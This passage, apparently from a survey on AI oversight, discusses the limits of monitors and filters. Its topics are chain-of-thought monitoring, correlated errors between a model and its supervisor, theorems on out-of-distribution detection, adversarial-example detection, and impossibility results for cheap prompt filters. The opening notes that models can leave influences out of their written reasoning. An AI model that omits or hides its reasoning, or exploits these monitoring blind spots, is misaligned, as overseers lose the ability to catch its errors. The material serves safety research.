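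Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a supervisor something between an output and an internal value. The supervisor can read this text without access to the weights, if the supplier's interface returns it, and may find a plan or a mistaken assumption that the final answer doesn't mention. But the text is not a direct record of the computation, and the model can leave out things that influenced its answer. Written reasoning may also become less useful to supervisors in later models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

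### Two networks that learned from the same data

Henriksson and colleagues left open whether using one network to monitor another makes a system safer. If both networks were trained on the same data, the answer depends partly on what is wrong with that data.

Training the supervisor on the same data as the detector can help when the data have a gap. An autoencoder trained without foggy images reconstructs them badly, and this poor reconstruction raises the alarm. But sharing data also hides mistakes in them. Suppose the people who labelled the training images overlooked everyone carrying an umbrella. The detector learns to ignore such people, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct images of them well, so the supervisor raises no alarm when the detector misses one.

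A supervisor that does the same task as the model and compares answers has a different weakness, because a gap in the data can lead both networks to the same wrong answer. Software engineers examined a similar problem long before neural networks were widely used. They hoped that programs written separately by several people from the same specification would fail on different inputs, so that comparing their results would expose nearly every failure.

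Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

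Their result undermines the assumption of independence, but not the use of a second program. From the published counts, one can work out that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed too in about 2% of cases. Under independence the figure would have been about 0.05%. Comparing two programs would therefore still have exposed at least 98% of the failures, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the joint failures by a factor of more than 30. (These were student programs for a single task, so the factor needn't carry over to other software.)

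Shared errors among language models seem to be much more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

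If a second model also gets wrong half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared errors, comparing their answers misses 30% of the first model's errors.

Even very similar networks can be useful, since the members of the steering ensembles differed only in their random starting values, yet they disagreed before most failures. One likely reason is that training forces the networks to agree only on images like those in the training data. A steering angle also varies continuously, so the networks can disagree in more ways than they could when choosing among four options. A team can't infer from either result how often its own model and supervisor will fail together, so it has to count joint failures on its own test data.

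### When can a supervisor learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Some limits would remain however good the data and design were. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked under what conditions a method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), considers a learning method $A$ that receives $n$ familiar examples $S$ and returns a rule. Detection is learnable if

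$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $D$ is a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data, and $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of a rule $h$ on that mixture. The condition requires the method to approach the best available rule for every mixture under consideration as the number of examples grows.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, familiar data alone are not generally enough for a supervisor to learn the best rule for rejecting inputs. Suppose 10% of the familiar images are hazy, and half of all images in service will be unfamiliar. If every unfamiliar image is hazy and looks just like a familiar hazy one, the best rule rejects haze and makes errors on only 5% of images, whereas accepting haze would cause errors on 50%. If the unfamiliar images are instead all dark, the best rule accepts haze and makes no errors.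 The familiar data are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help the supervisor choose between the rules.

Even without any overlap, detection is sometimes impossible to learn. For rules based on ordinary fully connected networks, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so we can't tell much from this condition alone about how much data a practical system would need.

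Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the earlier work by showing that a lack of overlap doesn't always make learning possible, even with no fixed limit on the number of examples. They also found conditions under which learning is possible. One is that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A supervisor can then accept only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of training examples grows.

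Covering the familiar inputs can still take an enormous number of examples. If those inputs fill a line of length 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1, five well-placed examples are enough. If they fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it takes at least 3.9 billion. A good encoder helps by describing images with features that vary in fewer ways and leave a wider gap.

These theorems cover every mixture in a broad class, including mixtures that may never occur, so they don't show that detection fails on any particular road or runway. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that methods work in practice partly because real data have helpful properties such as a gap. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere. Access to the model's hidden layers doesn't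 avoid the problem, because the theorems apply to rules that turn an input into a verdict, including those that pass the input through the model first.

### Detecting attacks is almost as hard as resisting them

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detecting an adversarially altered image is much closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. Detection seems easier because the supervisor only has to notice the alteration, while the model has to find the right label.

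The theorem concerns an attacker who can move an image $x$ by at most a distance $\epsilon$, measured for example by the largest change to any pixel. A classifier with a detector is robust on $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the input. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

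1. Give the altered image $\hat x$ to the original system. If the system returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. The system is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the image, it gives the right label.

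Researchers can use this result to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. If a detector for CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 90% against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, there must be a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79% against changes of that size. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. When researchers retested many of these detectors, the protection failed completely.

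Building the classifier is impractical because searching every nearby image takes far too much computation, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier did. Tramèr argues that nobody yet knows how to use more computation to gain robustness, and that the shortage of training data seems to be the tighter limit. The construction needs no additional data, so a breakthrough in detection should be as surprising as one in classification. This argument depends on the current state of the field, which could change, and is not part of the proof.

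Detection can still be useful despite the theorem. For example, a detector robust at 8/255 is valuable if the best classifier is robust only at 4/255. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to fog, a worn lens or an unknown type of vehicle, where no attacker is searching for the worst possible change. Like the limits on learning, the theorem applies whether or not the detector can read the model's hidden layers.

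### Filters that compute less than the model

Operators want a language model's supervisor to need much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The result covers filters that may query the model while they are being trained but don't have full access to the model's design and weights.

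The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. That is a good reason to be cautious, but it gives no estimate of how likely such a weakness is in a model trained for ordinary use. Tests of systems such as Constitutional Classifiers are better evidence about the models those systems protect, though no number of failed attacks can prove that every attack will fail.

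Reading the answer as well as the prompt often helps. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build if the harm is easy to recognise in the text. Their second main result concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. In some such cases, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it uses more computation than the model.

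Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that access to its inputs and outputs alone is not enough. This goes further than their theorems, which rule out a guarantee for every possible model but do not rule out filters that work well on many real ones. The theorems also do not show that a supervisor with access to the weights would succeed. It would have to find the harmful computation inside the model, and nobody can yet do that reliably for today's large language models.
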